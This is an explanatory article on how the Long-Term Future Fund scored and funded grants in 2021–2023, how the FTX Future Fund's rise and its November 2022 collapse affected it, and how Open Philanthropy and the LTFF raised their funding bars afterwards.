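# The Long-Term Future Fund in 2022 and the Rise and Collapse of the FTX Future Fund

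## What was the Long-Term Future Fund, and how did it choose its grants?

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) is a charitable fund that tries to lower the risk of global catastrophes by making mostly small grants to individuals and new projects. The largest share of its money goes to work on risks from advanced artificial intelligence, and a considerably smaller share goes to work on pandemics. The fund grew out of effective altruism, a movement concerned with doing as much good as possible with limited money and time. It belongs to the movement's longtermist wing, whose members put great weight on how present choices affect the distant future. In 2022 the LTFF grew quickly alongside a new and far richer fund, the FTX Future Fund, which collapsed that November together with the cryptocurrency exchange FTX.

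The LTFF was part of EA Funds, which ran three other funds, including the EA Infrastructure Fund (EAIF) for projects that support the effective altruism community. Asya Bergal, who had chaired the LTFF since February 2021, explained in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* (2023) that EA Funds was a "fiscally sponsored project" of Effective Ventures. This means that EA Funds had no charity of its own and worked under the legal status of an existing one. A gift to the LTFF was legally a gift to the British or the American arm of Effective Ventures.

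### What the fund paid for

The fund's grants for the second half of 2021, listed in *Long-Term Future Fund: December 2021 grant recommendations* (Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, 2022), give an idea of the range of work it supported. A summer fellowship that brought researchers from other disciplines into AI safety got $305,000. A doctoral student at Columbia got $90,000 to finish a thesis on AI systems that can report their own actions, and a professor in New Zealand got $27,000 to hire someone to study which islands could survive a catastrophe that blocks out the sun. One applicant asked for $2,230 to spend six weeks studying data science and forecasting. Another, hoping to work in biosecurity, received $250,000 for a four-year biology degree in California. Bergal, who evaluated that application, worried that paying for undergraduate degrees would attract people who only pretended to care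 about the cause.

Few other funders would have considered most of these. The fund manager Oliver Habryka explained why in the Long-Term Future Fund's public question-and-answer session in December 2020. Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), the largest funder in the area, very rarely made grants below about $300,000, and many private donors disliked giving to individuals or very young organisations because such gifts were not tax-deductible. EA Funds had the legal structure to handle both. Adam Gleave, another manager, also reckoned that AI safety organisations could grow by only 10–30% a year while still training new staff properly, so a grant for independent work could support a promising person until a job opened up.

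One donor in the same session objected that the fund's public description was misleading because it named AI and pandemics side by side. By the donor's count, AI had received over half of the money granted so far, about nineteen times as much as pandemics. Jonas Vollmer, then head of EA Funds, replied that few people applied for grants to work on pandemics. This limited what the fund could do, because its managers mostly chose among the applications they received and seldom looked for projects themselves.

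### A committee of part-time managers

In the second half of 2021, the regular managers were Bergal, Gleave, Habryka and Evan Hubinger, and "guest managers" joined for some months at a time. Almost all had demanding jobs elsewhere. Bergal, who chaired the fund, also worked at Open Philanthropy, its biggest institutional donor. EA Funds later set out to end this overlap. According to Bergal, managers generally spent three to ten hours a week on the fund. The fund asked for at least five, but managers often worked less.

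This arrangement gave the LTFF access to people who worked in AI safety. It also had drawbacks, and former managers disagreed about the remedy. Rebecca Kagan, who had served on the fund, wrote in reply to Bergal's reflections that busy evaluators rely on their own networks. Applicants whom somebody already knew were therefore much more likely to get money, and new organisations with large budgets fared badly because they took so long to assess. Kagan wanted managers with more time, even if they had less expertise. But when a less experienced evaluator summarised an application, Bergal could not tell how far to trust the summary and ended up reading the whole application as well, which slowed the step that was already the bottleneck. Both accounts are consistent with a fund whose managers had too few hours.

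### Scoring an application

The Long-Term Future Fund's *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?*, an August 2023 post by Linch Zhang and Caleb Parikh, describes how the fund evaluates applications. Suppose a recent machine-learning graduate asks for $40,000 to spend six months on AI safety research. The application goes to one manager, the principal investigator, who weighs the likely benefits, possible harms and cost, then scores it from −5 to +5, where zero means no impact. Other managers may add their own scores. The fund approves the grant if the average is above a threshold, the funding bar.

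Suppose the principal investigator gives the graduate's application +3, a second manager gives it +2 and a third gives it +1.5. The average is 6.5 ÷ 3, or about 2.17. The graduate gets the money if the bar is 2.0 but not if it is 2.5.

Averaging the scores lets one very enthusiastic manager get a grant approved that most of the committee would have voted down, provided the others are lukewarm and not opposed. This suits a fund that expects many of its projects to fail and a few to do very well. The scores are less precise than they look, though. Managers mainly wanted to know which side of the bar an application fell on, so they scored carefully near the bar and loosely everywhere else, and a 4.2 was not reliably better than a 3.6. By 2023, a single manager usually examined each application and Bergal gave it a second look, so the average often rested on very few opinions.

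Zhang described a typical borderline application. A student or recent graduate of a leading university asks for six to twelve months' pay to do research that a respected mentor likes but the fund's managers find unexciting. The applicant shows real interest and some ability, but nothing exceptional. Zhang guessed that the median application of this type would fall a little short of a bar of 2.5 and just clear one of 2.0. A half-point difference in the bar could therefore decide whether many early-career applicants, who were among the people the fund existed to serve, received grants.

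### Why the bar moves with the money

A score measures how good a project seems, but whether the fund should pay for it also depends on what else the money could buy. For example, the graduate, with an average score of 2.17, might be one of five applicants who each want $40,000. The other four average 3.4, 2.8, 2.6 and 1.6. A fund with $120,000 should pay for the top three, which sets the bar at about 2.5. With another $40,000, it should also pay for the graduate, which lowers the bar to about 2.0 even though the graduate's project is the same.

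Parikh did the same exercise on real data, ranking six months of applications by score and adding up their cost from the top. With applications from 2023, a bar of 2.5 corresponded to roughly $5 million of grants over six months, and a bar of 2.0 to roughly $7.5 million.

In the 2020 session, one of the Long-Term Future Fund's managers described a simpler rule: the fund generally approved every project that cleared a fixed bar, then 2.5, and did not formally take its own balance into account. If there were more good applications than donations could cover, the managers would try to raise more money. If there were more donations than good applications could use, they would tell donors so, and would consider lowering the bar only after consulting the largest donors. In their 2023 post, Zhang and Parikh put the bar at 2.0 for the period before November 2022, so it had fallen by half a point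 at some time in between, although Gleave warned in 2020 that scores from different rounds were not directly comparable.

The fund smoothed its spending over months but not over years. The managers might spread an unexpectedly large gift in August across the autumn, but they would not save a windfall for a leaner year. Instead, they would look harder for applicants and lower the bar for funding. In a poor year they would raise the bar or send applicants to other funders. Zhang and Parikh gave several reasons for this policy. The managers were not experts on when longtermist money does the most good, and thought donors should decide that for themselves by giving or holding back. EA Funds could not invest unspent money as aggressively as a wealthy individual or a large foundation could. Donors had also complained in the past when funds were slow to pay out.

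These are sensible reasons for a small fund among larger ones, since a donor who wants to save can do so without the LTFF's help. But the fund therefore had almost no reserves. In December 2020 it held about $315,000, enough for ten or eleven weeks at its spending rate then of about $1.5 million a year.

### From three rounds a year to rolling applications

Until mid-2021, the LTFF took applications in three rounds a year. EA Funds had announced deadlines of 7 March, 13 June and 3 October 2021 and 6 February 2022, with decisions about four weeks after each. Under that schedule, someone who had an idea on 4 October would have waited until early March for an answer. One commenter on the change knew of several people who had moved on to work they thought less valuable because no round was open when they needed funding.

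The rounds ended in June 2021, when Jonas Vollmer (2021) announced in *You can now apply to EA Funds anytime!* that people could apply to the LTFF and the EAIF at any time. The funds aimed to decide most applications within 21 days and all of them within 42, and would consider requests from $1,000 to $500,000 or more. Anyone could also suggest grants for other people.

Bergal regarded this as the biggest change of those years and thought it had made the fund considerably more useful, because it brought in projects that no other funder would have seen. But it was hard to manage with part-time staff. Under the old system, a manager with a full-time job elsewhere could set aside a few busy weeks three times a year. Now there were more applications, each with its own deadline, and somebody had to work steadily to stop a queue from forming. The managers had no formal boss at the fund who could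 hold them to their hours, so much of the tracking and chasing fell to Bergal, who had started as an ordinary manager who also handed out the applications.

The fund's published write-ups became shorter during 2021. In spring, the managers were still publishing several paragraphs of reasoning on a single grant. Many of the entries for late 2021 are one sentence long, which Bergal and colleagues attributed to more grants and too little time. Discussion among the managers also declined, and Bergal later described a shift from a "lively epistemic forum" to a "solitary grantmaking machine".

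### How much the fund had grown before 2022

In 2020 the LTFF received 211 applications and funded 34 of them, or 16%, for about $1.3 million. Growth began in the next round, while the fixed deadlines were still in place. *The Long-Term Future Fund has room for more funding, right now* (Bergal, 2021) reported 129 applications for that round. The median request was about $50,000, up from $25,000 in a comparable round in April 2019, partly because applicants were asking for higher salaries. The LTFF's *May 2021* (2021) grant report gives the outcome of that round, and the last report for 2021 shows spending still rising.

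| Period | Applications | Grants or grantees | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020, whole year | 211 | 34 | about $1.3M | about $38,000 |
| November 2020 to April 2021 | 129 in the main round | 27 | $1.65M | about $61,000 |
| Second half of 2021 | – | 34 | $2.08M | about $61,000 |

The two 2021 reports together cover about $3.7 million in grants, nearly three times the 2020 total. The fund made all of these grants before the FTX Future Fund opened in February 2022.

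The fund may have become less selective as it grew. Bergal, who had followed every grant closely, did not think so in March 2021 and believed that the previous team would have made much the same decisions. But the share of applications funded rose later that year. In the spring round, the managers rejected 33 applications without a full evaluation and funded 25 of the other 96, or 26%. In the second half of the year, they funded 54% of the applications that passed the initial screening. Lowering the bar from 2.5 to 2.0 would produce an increase like that, but so would stricter initial screening or better applicants, and the published figures are not enough to distinguish among the three. The EAIF had an even higher rate, 71%, between May and August 2021. In *May-August 2021*, Daniel, Shlegeris and colleagues (2021) acknowledged that this looked high, but they rechecked their decisions and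 tentatively stood by them.

### The turn to large donors

Small donors could not keep up with spending on this scale. The spring 2021 round used up most of the LTFF's balance, and Bergal thought the fund could spend between $4 million and $8 million that year without lowering its standards. The managers therefore turned to institutions, and at the end of 2021 they secured $1,417,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, another grantmaker concerned with catastrophic risks, and $2,583,000 from Open Philanthropy. The grants total exactly $4,000,000, which suggests that Open Philanthropy topped up the first grant to reach an agreed total. Bergal and colleagues expected the LTFF to rely mainly on large funders from then on. The EAIF was in the same position. Its donations were falling, it had a funding gap of more than $3 million a year, and it was applying to Open Philanthropy.

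Good Ventures' *Effective Altruism Funds — Regranting Support* lists a larger award of $7,783,000, dated February 2022. Good Ventures is the foundation that supplied most of Open Philanthropy's money. Open Philanthropy describes the award as two grants over two years, to be shared by the EAIF and the LTFF, and does not publish the split.

The $2,583,000 was probably part of this award, not additional to it. Subtracting the LTFF's grant from the award leaves exactly $5,200,000, a round sum that may have been the EAIF's share. That would give the EAIF $2.6 million a year, close to the gap its managers had reported. The dates are also compatible. In December 2021 Vollmer wrote that both funds had recently received large amounts, some of which EA Funds had yet to process, so a grant agreed that winter could easily carry a February date. This evidence isn't proof, but if the interpretation is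 right, the LTFF entered 2022 with $4 million of new institutional money and no further share of the $7.8 million to come.

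## How did the FTX Future Fund's money change the LTFF's grantmaking in 2022?

The LTFF had just raised $4 million, a large sum for a fund that had spent $1.3 million in 2020. But in late February 2022 the charitable foundation of the FTX exchange launched the much larger Future Fund, which hoped to give away at least $100 million that year and perhaps as much as $1 billion. Most of the money came from FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, whose fortune was estimated at $24 billion. The two funds had confusingly similar names and the same broad purpose, but no formal connection.

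### The Future Fund's three channels

The Future Fund's staff wanted to spend 2022 testing new ways to give money away on a large scale. They began with an open call for applications on 28 February. They published examples of projects they would like to see, kept the form short, advertised on Twitter and closed the call after three weeks. They received more than 1,700 applications and funded 69 of them, about 4%, for $27 million. They thought the open call had gone somewhat worse than expected and had no plans to repeat it in the next few months.

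The regranting programme started with 20 people and had more than 100 by early April. Each regrantor had a budget of between $100,000 and a few million dollars. When a regrantor recommended a grant, Future Fund staff checked it for possible harms, conflicts of interest and effects on the community, and usually answered within 72 hours. The Future Fund paid regrantors according to the volume and quality of their grants, and paid more if its own staff later chose to fund a project that a regrantor had started. More than 60 other people had no budget but could recommend grants through a quick form. The staff set aside over $100 million for this trial, which was to last until the end of September.

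The staff also made grants themselves when they came across projects they liked. By mid-June they had made only 25 such grants, but these accounted for more than half of the money.

| Channel, to mid-June 2022 | Grants | Total | Mean grant | Grants under $50,000 | AI grants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regranting | 168 | $31M | about $185,000 | 110 | 60 ($11M) |
| Open call | 69 | $27M | about $390,000 | 6 | 15 ($5M) |
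| Staff-led | 25 | $73M | about $2.9M | 3 | 1 ($5M) |
| All | 262 | about $132M | about $500,000 | 119 | 76 ($20M) |

(The totals differ slightly from the sums of the rows because of rounding.)

AI was less central to the Future Fund than to the LTFF. It received 15% of the Future Fund's money, less than either effective altruism or biosecurity and disaster recovery. But that 15% came to $20 million in under four months, about twice what the LTFF spent on all causes in 2022.

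### Where the two funds overlapped

The Future Fund and the LTFF may have served more of the same people than their average grants, about $500,000 and $35,000 respectively, suggest. Forty-one very large grants accounted for $109 million of the Future Fund's money and raised its average. But 119 of its 262 grants were for less than $50,000 and totaled only about $2 million. Regrantors made 110 of those 119.

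The Future Fund made more than 30 small grants a month in its first months, while the LTFF was making about 20 grants a month of all sizes. Some of those small grants were for work the LTFF would not have considered. The LTFF's managers also believed that they made more small grants than any other longtermist funder between March 2022 and March 2023. Even so, an early-career AI researcher who wanted $30,000 in spring 2022 could ask a Future Fund regrantor as well as the LTFF, provided they knew one.

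The Future Fund did not publish a list of its regrantors, and one reader of its first public update guessed that applicants would have swamped them if it had. Once the open call closed, people without the right contacts had no obvious way to seek its funding. In mid-2022 Linchuan Zhang, then a manager at the LTFF, urged people in that position to apply to the LTFF instead. Zhang said the LTFF was keen to hear from people who wanted to train for AI safety research and was better equipped to assess them than many individual regrantors were. In *Some unfun lessons I learned as a junior grantmaker* (2022), Zhang described starting at the LTFF in January and more recently doing a significant amount of other grantmaking as well.

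The Future Fund could have reduced applications to the LTFF by funding applicants first, or increased them by spreading the idea that money was available for this kind of work. The numbers fit the second possibility better. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023) reported that the LTFF received an average of 35 applications a month in the second half of 2021 and 69 a month in 2022. But applications had been rising before the Future Fund existed, and the LTFF had begun to accept them all year round only in mid-2021, so some of the increase would probably have happened anyway.

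### How much the LTFF spent

The LTFF's managers published three totals for this period. The largest, $12 million, covers sixteen months, though people sometimes quote it as the total for 2022. The three totals agree well once converted to monthly rates.

| Period | Grants | Total | Grants per month | Spending per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar year 2022 | about 250 | about $10M | about 21 | about $0.83M |
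| March 2022 to March 2023 | 263 | about $9.1M | 20–22 | $0.70–0.76M |
| January 2022 to April 2023 | 327 | $12.16M | about 20 | $0.76M |

*Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)* (Zhang, 2023) gives the figure for calendar 2022, which is rounded. The $12.16 million is the amount the fund had paid out; its managers had recommended $13.0 million. Two of the three periods run several months past the collapse of FTX, so their figures don't reflect the boom alone.

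The LTFF made about $4.7 million of grants between November 2020 and December 2021. That total includes $3.7 million from its spring and late-2021 reports. *July 2021*, by Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, lists the other 18 grants, worth $982,469. Spending roughly doubled in 2022, but it had grown faster in 2021, before the Future Fund existed.

The LTFF's grantmaking grew in 2022 mostly because the fund made more grants, going from five or six a month to about 20. The average grant fell from about $60,000 to between $35,000 and $40,000. If abundant money had simply made the managers more generous to each applicant, the average grant would probably have risen.

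The published figures don't show that the LTFF's growth depended directly on Bankman-Fried's fortune. Open Philanthropy provided about 45% of the LTFF's funding in 2022. The $1,417,000 the fund secured at the end of 2021 came from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2021-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*. Tallinn had given $675,000 earlier that year.

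### Two of the larger grants

In February 2022 the LTFF gave $200,000 to pay for four months of work by the three founders of Manifold Markets, a website where people bet play money on future events. It was Zhang's first substantial investigation, and Zhang felt unsure about the grant at the time. Zhang thought that $200,000 was a good price for getting three engineers of roughly Google's standard to work on longtermist projects, and that effective altruism had few software teams that worked well together. Prediction markets had little to do with the case for the grant. The founders had not yet decided whether Manifold would be a business or a charity, though they later chose a business.

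Zhang's notes from March 2022 were enthusiastic about the Manifold team. By June 2023, Manifold had done as well as expected or slightly better, and Zhang was still broadly glad that it existed, but was "more confused" about the value of the grant. The grant had looked clearly good when funding was plentiful, but start-up valuations had since fallen and effective altruism had lost a large part of its funding. The $200,000 could now have paid for other unfunded work, and would have covered nearly six grants of average size.

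The LTFF also gave $316,000 in June 2022 to SERI MATS, an eight-week programme that pairs aspiring AI safety researchers with experienced mentors. Caleb Parikh of EA Funds wrote that junior researchers had very few other ways to try this kind of work, and often had to find a mentor by cold email or at a conference. SERI MATS had seven mentors when the LTFF funded it and 15 by the time of Parikh's account, and it consistently had more qualified applicants than places. Many of its graduates then asked the LTFF to pay for independent research, so the fund would need more money later to support them.

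### Did abundant money lower the bar?

Some evidence suggests that the LTFF became less demanding in 2022 because money was so easy to find. The funding bar fell from 2.5 in December 2020 to 2.0 at some time before November 2022, when the managers raised it again. Bergal and colleagues estimated that 28% of the grants from earlier in 2022 would not have met the new bar. At about 20 grants a month, that is between 50 and 60 grants from January to October. The fund also made about 30 grants for every 100 applications between March 2022 and March 2023, up from 16 in 2020.

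The 28% figure is the share of grants that fell between the lower bar and the higher one, assuming that the managers scored applications consistently. It does not show when the bar came down, which we need to know to judge the Future Fund's effect. The best guide to the timing is the share of applications that the managers approved after the initial screening.

| Period | Approved, of applications that passed screening |
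|---|---|
| Spring 2021 round | 26% |
| Second half of 2021 | 54% |
| January 2022 to April 2023 | 50% |

The approval rate jumped in 2021, before the Future Fund opened. The last figure includes about six months under the higher bar, which would have lowered it. But if the higher bar cut approvals by 28% from November 2022 on, and the quality of applications stayed the same, the approval rate before November would have been about 57%. That is only slightly above the rate in late 2021, which suggests that the LTFF loosened its standards little further in 2022.

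The Long-Term Future Fund's report for July 2021 supports this. In it, a manager described a grant that let an applicant go part-time to study for a doctorate as "quite marginal". The manager admitted having a weak case for another grant, which would have funded a competition to build better measures of happiness, and relied on the applicant's track record. The applicant did not take the money in the end. The manager also generally favoured funding most people who cared about AI safety and wanted to learn machine learning. One would expect such grants from a fund with a low bar, and they came seven months before the Future Fund's launch.

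Stricter screening or better applicants could also have raised the approval rate, and the managers did not announce a lower bar in the updates that opened their reports on 2021. In the Long-Term Future Fund's 2023 post on marginal grants, Zhang and Parikh added that the fund had never spent $7.5 million in any six months before November 2022, because too few applications had cleared even the lower bar of 2.0.

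FTX's money could still plausibly have affected the LTFF's grantmaking even if none of it reached the LTFF. Bergal and colleagues wrote that in late 2021 they sought institutional money so that they could make every grant above "the bar for longtermist spending". This suggests they judged grants against what the whole field could afford, not only against the LTFF's own bank balance. They gave a similar reason for raising the bar at the end of 2022, when the field had less money. If they applied this reasoning consistently, a richer field would have justified a lower bar. Bankman-Fried's wealth already counted towards the field's resources in 2021, so expectations of his giving could have influenced the managers before the Future Fund made any grants.

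The Future Fund may also have helped the LTFF keep its bar at 2.0 in 2022. Applications doubled that year, and a fund with a fixed budget would normally have become more selective. The LTFF didn't have to, because it had enough money of its own and its managers had little reason to think that a borderline grant was taking money from something much better. This is a weaker effect than the lowering of standards usually attributed to the boom, but it fits the dates.

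### The dispute over free spending

Many people in effective altruism were uneasy about the new money long before it disappeared. By spring 2022, student groups were paying for restaurant dinners, retreats and flights to conferences. Critics worried that this spending looked self-serving to outsiders and made people less willing to question longtermism. One critic had heard people discuss, perhaps as a joke, whether it was worth pretending to be an effective altruist for a free trip.

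William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found the movement and was also advising the Future Fund, replied to these worries in May. In MacAskill (2022), *EA and the current funding situation*, he accepted that waste and extravagance could damage the movement, but thought it was more likely to fail by doing too little. He gave the example of a funder who makes 100 grants of $100,000 each, 99 of which achieve nothing. The other grant reveals a project that can absorb $100 million and do 20% more good per dollar than the least valuable project the funder would otherwise support. Moving $100 million to that project gains as much as an extra $20 million would have, and the 100 grants cost only $10 million.

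The arithmetic is right, but it works only for a funder with another $100 million to spend. If the funder has only $10 million left after the experiment, the gain is worth $2 million, and the experiment has lost money. MacAskill warned that the total could fall by a lot, "especially if FTX crashes", but his case for many cheap experiments depended on that money arriving.

Oliver Habryka, one of the LTFF's own managers, thought MacAskill had missed the biggest danger, which was that easy money would reward deception and attract people willing to deceive. He feared a "market for lemons", in which buyers cannot tell good products from bad ones and the good ones disappear. He expected that within five years some people might work full-time on getting money or status out of the movement's leaders. He also noticed that he had begun to ask which plans could use up all the money instead of which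 were most likely to succeed. He tentatively concluded that the rush to expand was not worth it. This change in his thinking is the clearest sign that the boom influenced at least one LTFF manager, although Habryka did not connect it with any particular grant.

Ben Kuhn made a related argument about grift. He thought that if half of the money went to people who did not care about the cause, the movement would lose far more than half of its effectiveness, because such people would seek power, hide bad news and drive out honest colleagues until almost everyone who remained was a grifter. He drew this pattern from large companies. His evidence from effective altruism was thin. He had some second-hand remarks about how easy it was to get free things, and one well-funded person had admitted that their work barely fitted the donor's goals.

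Some readers replied that money was much harder to get than people thought, and that nobody could keep getting it without results. The first point fits the Future Fund's open call, which rejected about 96% of applicants, better than it fits the LTFF, which approved about half of the applications it fully considered. The second point is harder to defend for grants that pay people to study or explore, since these often produce nothing a funder can check. Others defended the spending itself, saying that in their experience extreme frugality had put off capable people and led organisations to waste staff time to save small sums.

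Habryka, a manager at the LTFF, explained in the report by Bergal and colleagues that he set pay by taking what the person could earn in industry and subtracting 30%. He wanted to pay enough to compete with technology companies, but not so much that people would apply for an easy income with little supervision. He also thought that self-employed people should get 20–40% more to cover costs such as health insurance and payroll taxes. For a self-employed person who could earn $150,000 in industry, this would raise pay from $105,000 to between $126,000 and $147,000. The increase offset much of the 30% discount, but the grantee had to pay those extra costs from it.

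### Too few hours, even before the collapse

The Future Fund's money did not give the LTFF's managers more time. One manager estimated in Zhang's question-and-answer session that the LTFF made about 250 grants a year with the equivalent of 1.5 full-time staff. If a full-time year is about 1,800 hours, they had a little over three hours for each of the roughly 830 applications that arrived in 2022, including administration and chasing late decisions. The same manager guessed that Open Philanthropy's comparable team made 350–450 grants with seven or eight full-time staff. That is about 50 grants per full-time equivalent, compared with more than 160 at the LTFF.

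The Future Fund had addressed this shortage by recruiting over 100 regrantors. One reader later asked why the LTFF could not find part-time managers as easily. Bergal replied that regrantors could choose projects that excited them and work on them when they liked, whereas an LTFF manager had to spend several hours every week on whatever applications came in. The LTFF's system was fairer to people without contacts, but it made the manager's job much less attractive.

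Public reporting fell behind first. The report on grants from July 2021 was already "substantially delayed" when it appeared. In summer 2022 a reader asked whether the LTFF and the EA Infrastructure Fund had stopped publishing reports. An LTFF manager answered that the number of grants had grown so much that the managers had little time to write about them, and hoped to publish the next report within a few weeks. It came out on 18 August, almost eight months after the end of the period it covered. The fund did not publish another until mid-2023.

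Bergal had stopped requiring these reports because the managers were overwhelmed with applications, and the fund had moved to a public database of grants. She hoped that individual managers would still write about their decisions, but few did, and she later thought it should have been obvious that this would happen without active encouragement. Since 2021, grantees had also been able to keep their grants out of the public reports. Between January 2022 and April 2023, 52 grantees did so, for grants worth $1.41 million, or about 11% of the money the managers recommended. Bergal defended both changes because they let the fund make more good grants, but they also meant that donors could see less of the managers' reasoning just as the number of grants was rising fastest.

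Applicants also waited longer than the fund had promised. EA Funds had aimed to decide most applications within 21 days, but the median between January 2022 and April 2023 was 29 days. That period includes the months after FTX collapsed, when delays got worse. But in August 2023, Bergal wrote that reliability had declined over the whole of the previous year, which began about three months before the collapse.

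## What did the collapse of FTX do to the LTFF?

The LTFF was already slow to answer applicants when FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. Bankman-Fried had used billions of dollars of customers' money to cover losses at his hedge fund, Alameda Research, and in 2023 a New York jury convicted him of fraud.

The Future Fund's team had resigned on Thursday 10 November, the day before the bankruptcy. In *The FTX Future Fund team has resigned*, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues (2022) wrote that they could no longer process grants and that the fund would probably fail to honour many of its commitments. They posted this at 02:04 UTC on 11 November, still the evening of the 10th in the United States. Fortune's *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (2022) also dates the resignation to the 10th.

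The broken promises came to about $90 million, according to an unnamed source in Financial Advisor's *Sam Bankman-Fried's Red Flags Were Seen in All Corners of His Empire*. That is roughly nine times what the LTFF spent in 2022, so the LTFF could have rescued only a small fraction of these projects.

### Unpaid grants and the fear of clawbacks

Some grantees had made plans that depended on money they never received. *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment* (Howcroft, 2023) describes Korbinian Kettnaker, who began a doctorate at Cambridge in October 2022 after the Future Fund promised him $158,000. He needed the money for fees of about £27,000 a year and living costs of £18,000. After the collapse, his college gave him until 31 January to find another funder. He found none, asked the college to hold his place for the rest of the academic year, and left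 on 1 February.

Other grantees had received their money but feared a clawback, in which a bankrupt company's estate demands the return of money it paid out before failing. Under American law this can apply to payments made in the 90 days before the bankruptcy filing, which for FTX meant from 13 August 2022. Most of the 262 grants that the Future Fund had made by mid-June would have fallen before this period if the fund paid them promptly. But estates can also pursue older gifts if the company was already insolvent when it gave them, so earlier grantees could not be sure they were safe.

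In February 2023 FTX asked people who had received payments from the bankrupt companies to return them by the end of the month, and warned that it might sue those who did not. FTX did not mention the Future Fund. One American grantee told Howcroft they were trying to give back more than $150,000. Mark Felger, a lawyer who had heard from about a dozen recipients of between $100,000 and $2 million, said none had received a formal demand and many intended to wait. The estate had two years from the bankruptcy to bring a claim, so recipients who waited might not know until then whether the money was safe to spend.

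The same American grantee guessed from the size of online groups that hundreds of university students had received between $10,000 and $50,000. That looks high, because the Future Fund had made only 119 grants of under $50,000 by mid-June, and not all of those went to students. But the LTFF normally made grants of this size, so these grantees were the most likely to turn to it.

### Open Philanthropy's pause and its emergency programme

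Open Philanthropy was the obvious source of replacement money, but it paused most of its new longtermist grantmaking on the same day. Holden Karnofsky, then one of its two chief executives, announced the pause in *Some comments on recent FTX-related events* (Karnofsky, 2022), less than four hours before the Future Fund team posted its resignation. He expected the pause to last about a month while staff worked out how selective they now needed to be. Open Philanthropy would keep its existing promises and still make some urgent grants, especially small ones that were very likely to meet the new standard.

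Readers disagreed about what Open Philanthropy owed to the Future Fund's grantees. One argued that Open Philanthropy should spend more than usual for a year or so, because it had long complained of a shortage of good projects that were ready to start, and now many were already running and had been vetted by trusted people. The reader added that letting them fail would discourage future founders. James Ozden replied that the Future Fund had vetted these projects when money was plentiful, so its approval did not show that they deserved money now. He suggested three months of funding to help people wind up weaker projects and move on. Ozden's point also applies to the LTFF, since the stranded grantees who came to it had been approved under a standard that longtermist funders no longer thought strict enough.

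In mid-November, Open Philanthropy opened a programme for affected grantees working on AI risk, biosecurity or building the longtermist community. *Open Phil is seeking applications from grantees impacted by recent events* invited applications from people who had never received their money, wanted to set it aside for FTX's creditors, or had been hurt by the collapse in other ways. The form was short, and applicants could attach what they had already sent to the Future Fund. Open Philanthropy would apply the same standard as in its other longtermist programmes, but give some weight to keeping existing work going.

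One reader asked whether Open Philanthropy could promise to cover any clawbacks. This would have cost little if the estate never pursued small grantees, and it would have spared people a lot of worry. Open Philanthropy said it did not expect to offer this. Another commenter pointed out that such a promise could make clawbacks more likely, because an estate has little reason to sue a graduate student with no money unless a rich backer would cover the claim.

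Open Philanthropy later reported $753,162 in grants to help individuals from this group change careers, which is close to what Ozden had suggested. It listed its awards to organisations separately, so the programme paid out more than this in total.

### Why the funding bar rose to 2.5

Open Philanthropy ended its pause around the end of December and adopted a higher bar for longtermist grants. Karnofsky (2023) explained in *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"* that staff ranked nearly all of their longtermist grants from the previous 18 months, along with some made by funders connected to FTX. They then estimated how much they could spend each year if their longtermist money had to last between 20 and 50 years, and set the bar to match that level of spending. About 40% of the money they had granted in those 18 months would clearly have met the new bar, and another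 30% would have met it under certain conditions. Karnofsky's best single estimate of the share that would have qualified was 55%.

The LTFF's managers raised their own bar from 2.0 to 2.5 at the end of 2022 and gave the same basic reason, that less money was available for longtermist projects as a whole. The new bar would have excluded 28% of earlier grants by number. Open Philanthropy's cut of about 45% is a share of money, so the two figures are comparable only if the weaker grants were of average size.

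The higher bars also had causes other than the collapse. Berger writes in *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023* that Open Philanthropy's available assets lost almost half their value during 2022, and Karnofsky had named the fall in Meta's share price and the growing number of longtermist projects as further reasons to be more selective. Since the LTFF relied on Open Philanthropy for much of its money, those losses would have put upward pressure on its bar even if FTX had survived.

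Oliver Habryka also began to reconsider how much the LTFF should pay people. Many good projects could no longer afford their previous salaries, and lower pay would have made the fund better able to survive another shock, but it would also have meant losing some talented people. He had not decided by mid-2023. The collapse influenced at least one small grant, $22,000 for meetups of readers of the blog Astral Codex Ten, because Habryka had become more interested in supporting communities outside effective altruism after FTX failed.

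### Was there a surge of applications?

Bergal confirmed that the collapse of FTX brought the LTFF more applications, but the increase was smaller than the usual account of a flood of stranded Future Fund grantees suggests. Applications rose from 69 a month in 2022 to 90 a month in the first part of 2023, a gain of 21 a month, or 30%. They had risen more between late 2021 and 2022, by 34 a month, and most of 2022 had passed before FTX failed.

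The jump in applications could have been sharper than the averages show, because the 2022 figure includes November and December, when the first stranded grantees would have applied. On the other hand, if applications climbed steadily through 2022, they could already have been close to 90 a month before the collapse. The LTFF has not published monthly numbers.

The extra applicants in 2023 may not all have come from the Future Fund. The LTFF's managers noticed that concern about AI was spreading quickly that year, which would have drawn new people into the field. Others came from training programmes. For example, three of the LTFF's grants in March and April 2023 extended work by participants in SERI MATS.

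Nobody has published a count of LTFF grants that replaced money from the Future Fund. The LTFF's report on this period lists 97 grants with decision dates from November 2022 to April 2023, and none of the descriptions mentions lost FTX funding. The closest is an $11,560 grant that included "bridge funding" to finish a report on AI governance, but the LTFF does not say there why the bridge funding was needed. Most entries are a single line about the project, so they might not show whether a grant replaced FTX money.

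If all of the 21 extra applications a month came from stranded grantees, 84 of them would have applied between January and April 2023. Bergal and colleagues gave an overall approval rate of 37.4%, counting applications that the managers rejected at first glance. At that rate, about 31 of the 84 would have received grants, costing a little over $1 million in total at the LTFF's usual grant size. This rough estimate leaves out anyone who applied in the last weeks of 2022, but it assumes that the whole increase came from FTX and that the higher bar made no difference. Even on these assumptions, the LTFF would have replaced only slightly more than 1% of the $90 million.

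### Fewer managers and harder decisions

The LTFF had no spare time to handle a 30% increase in applications, and the collapse also made each application harder to judge. Rejecting a good applicant by mistake now did more harm because they had fewer other places to apply, and a mistaken grant was more likely to displace a better one.

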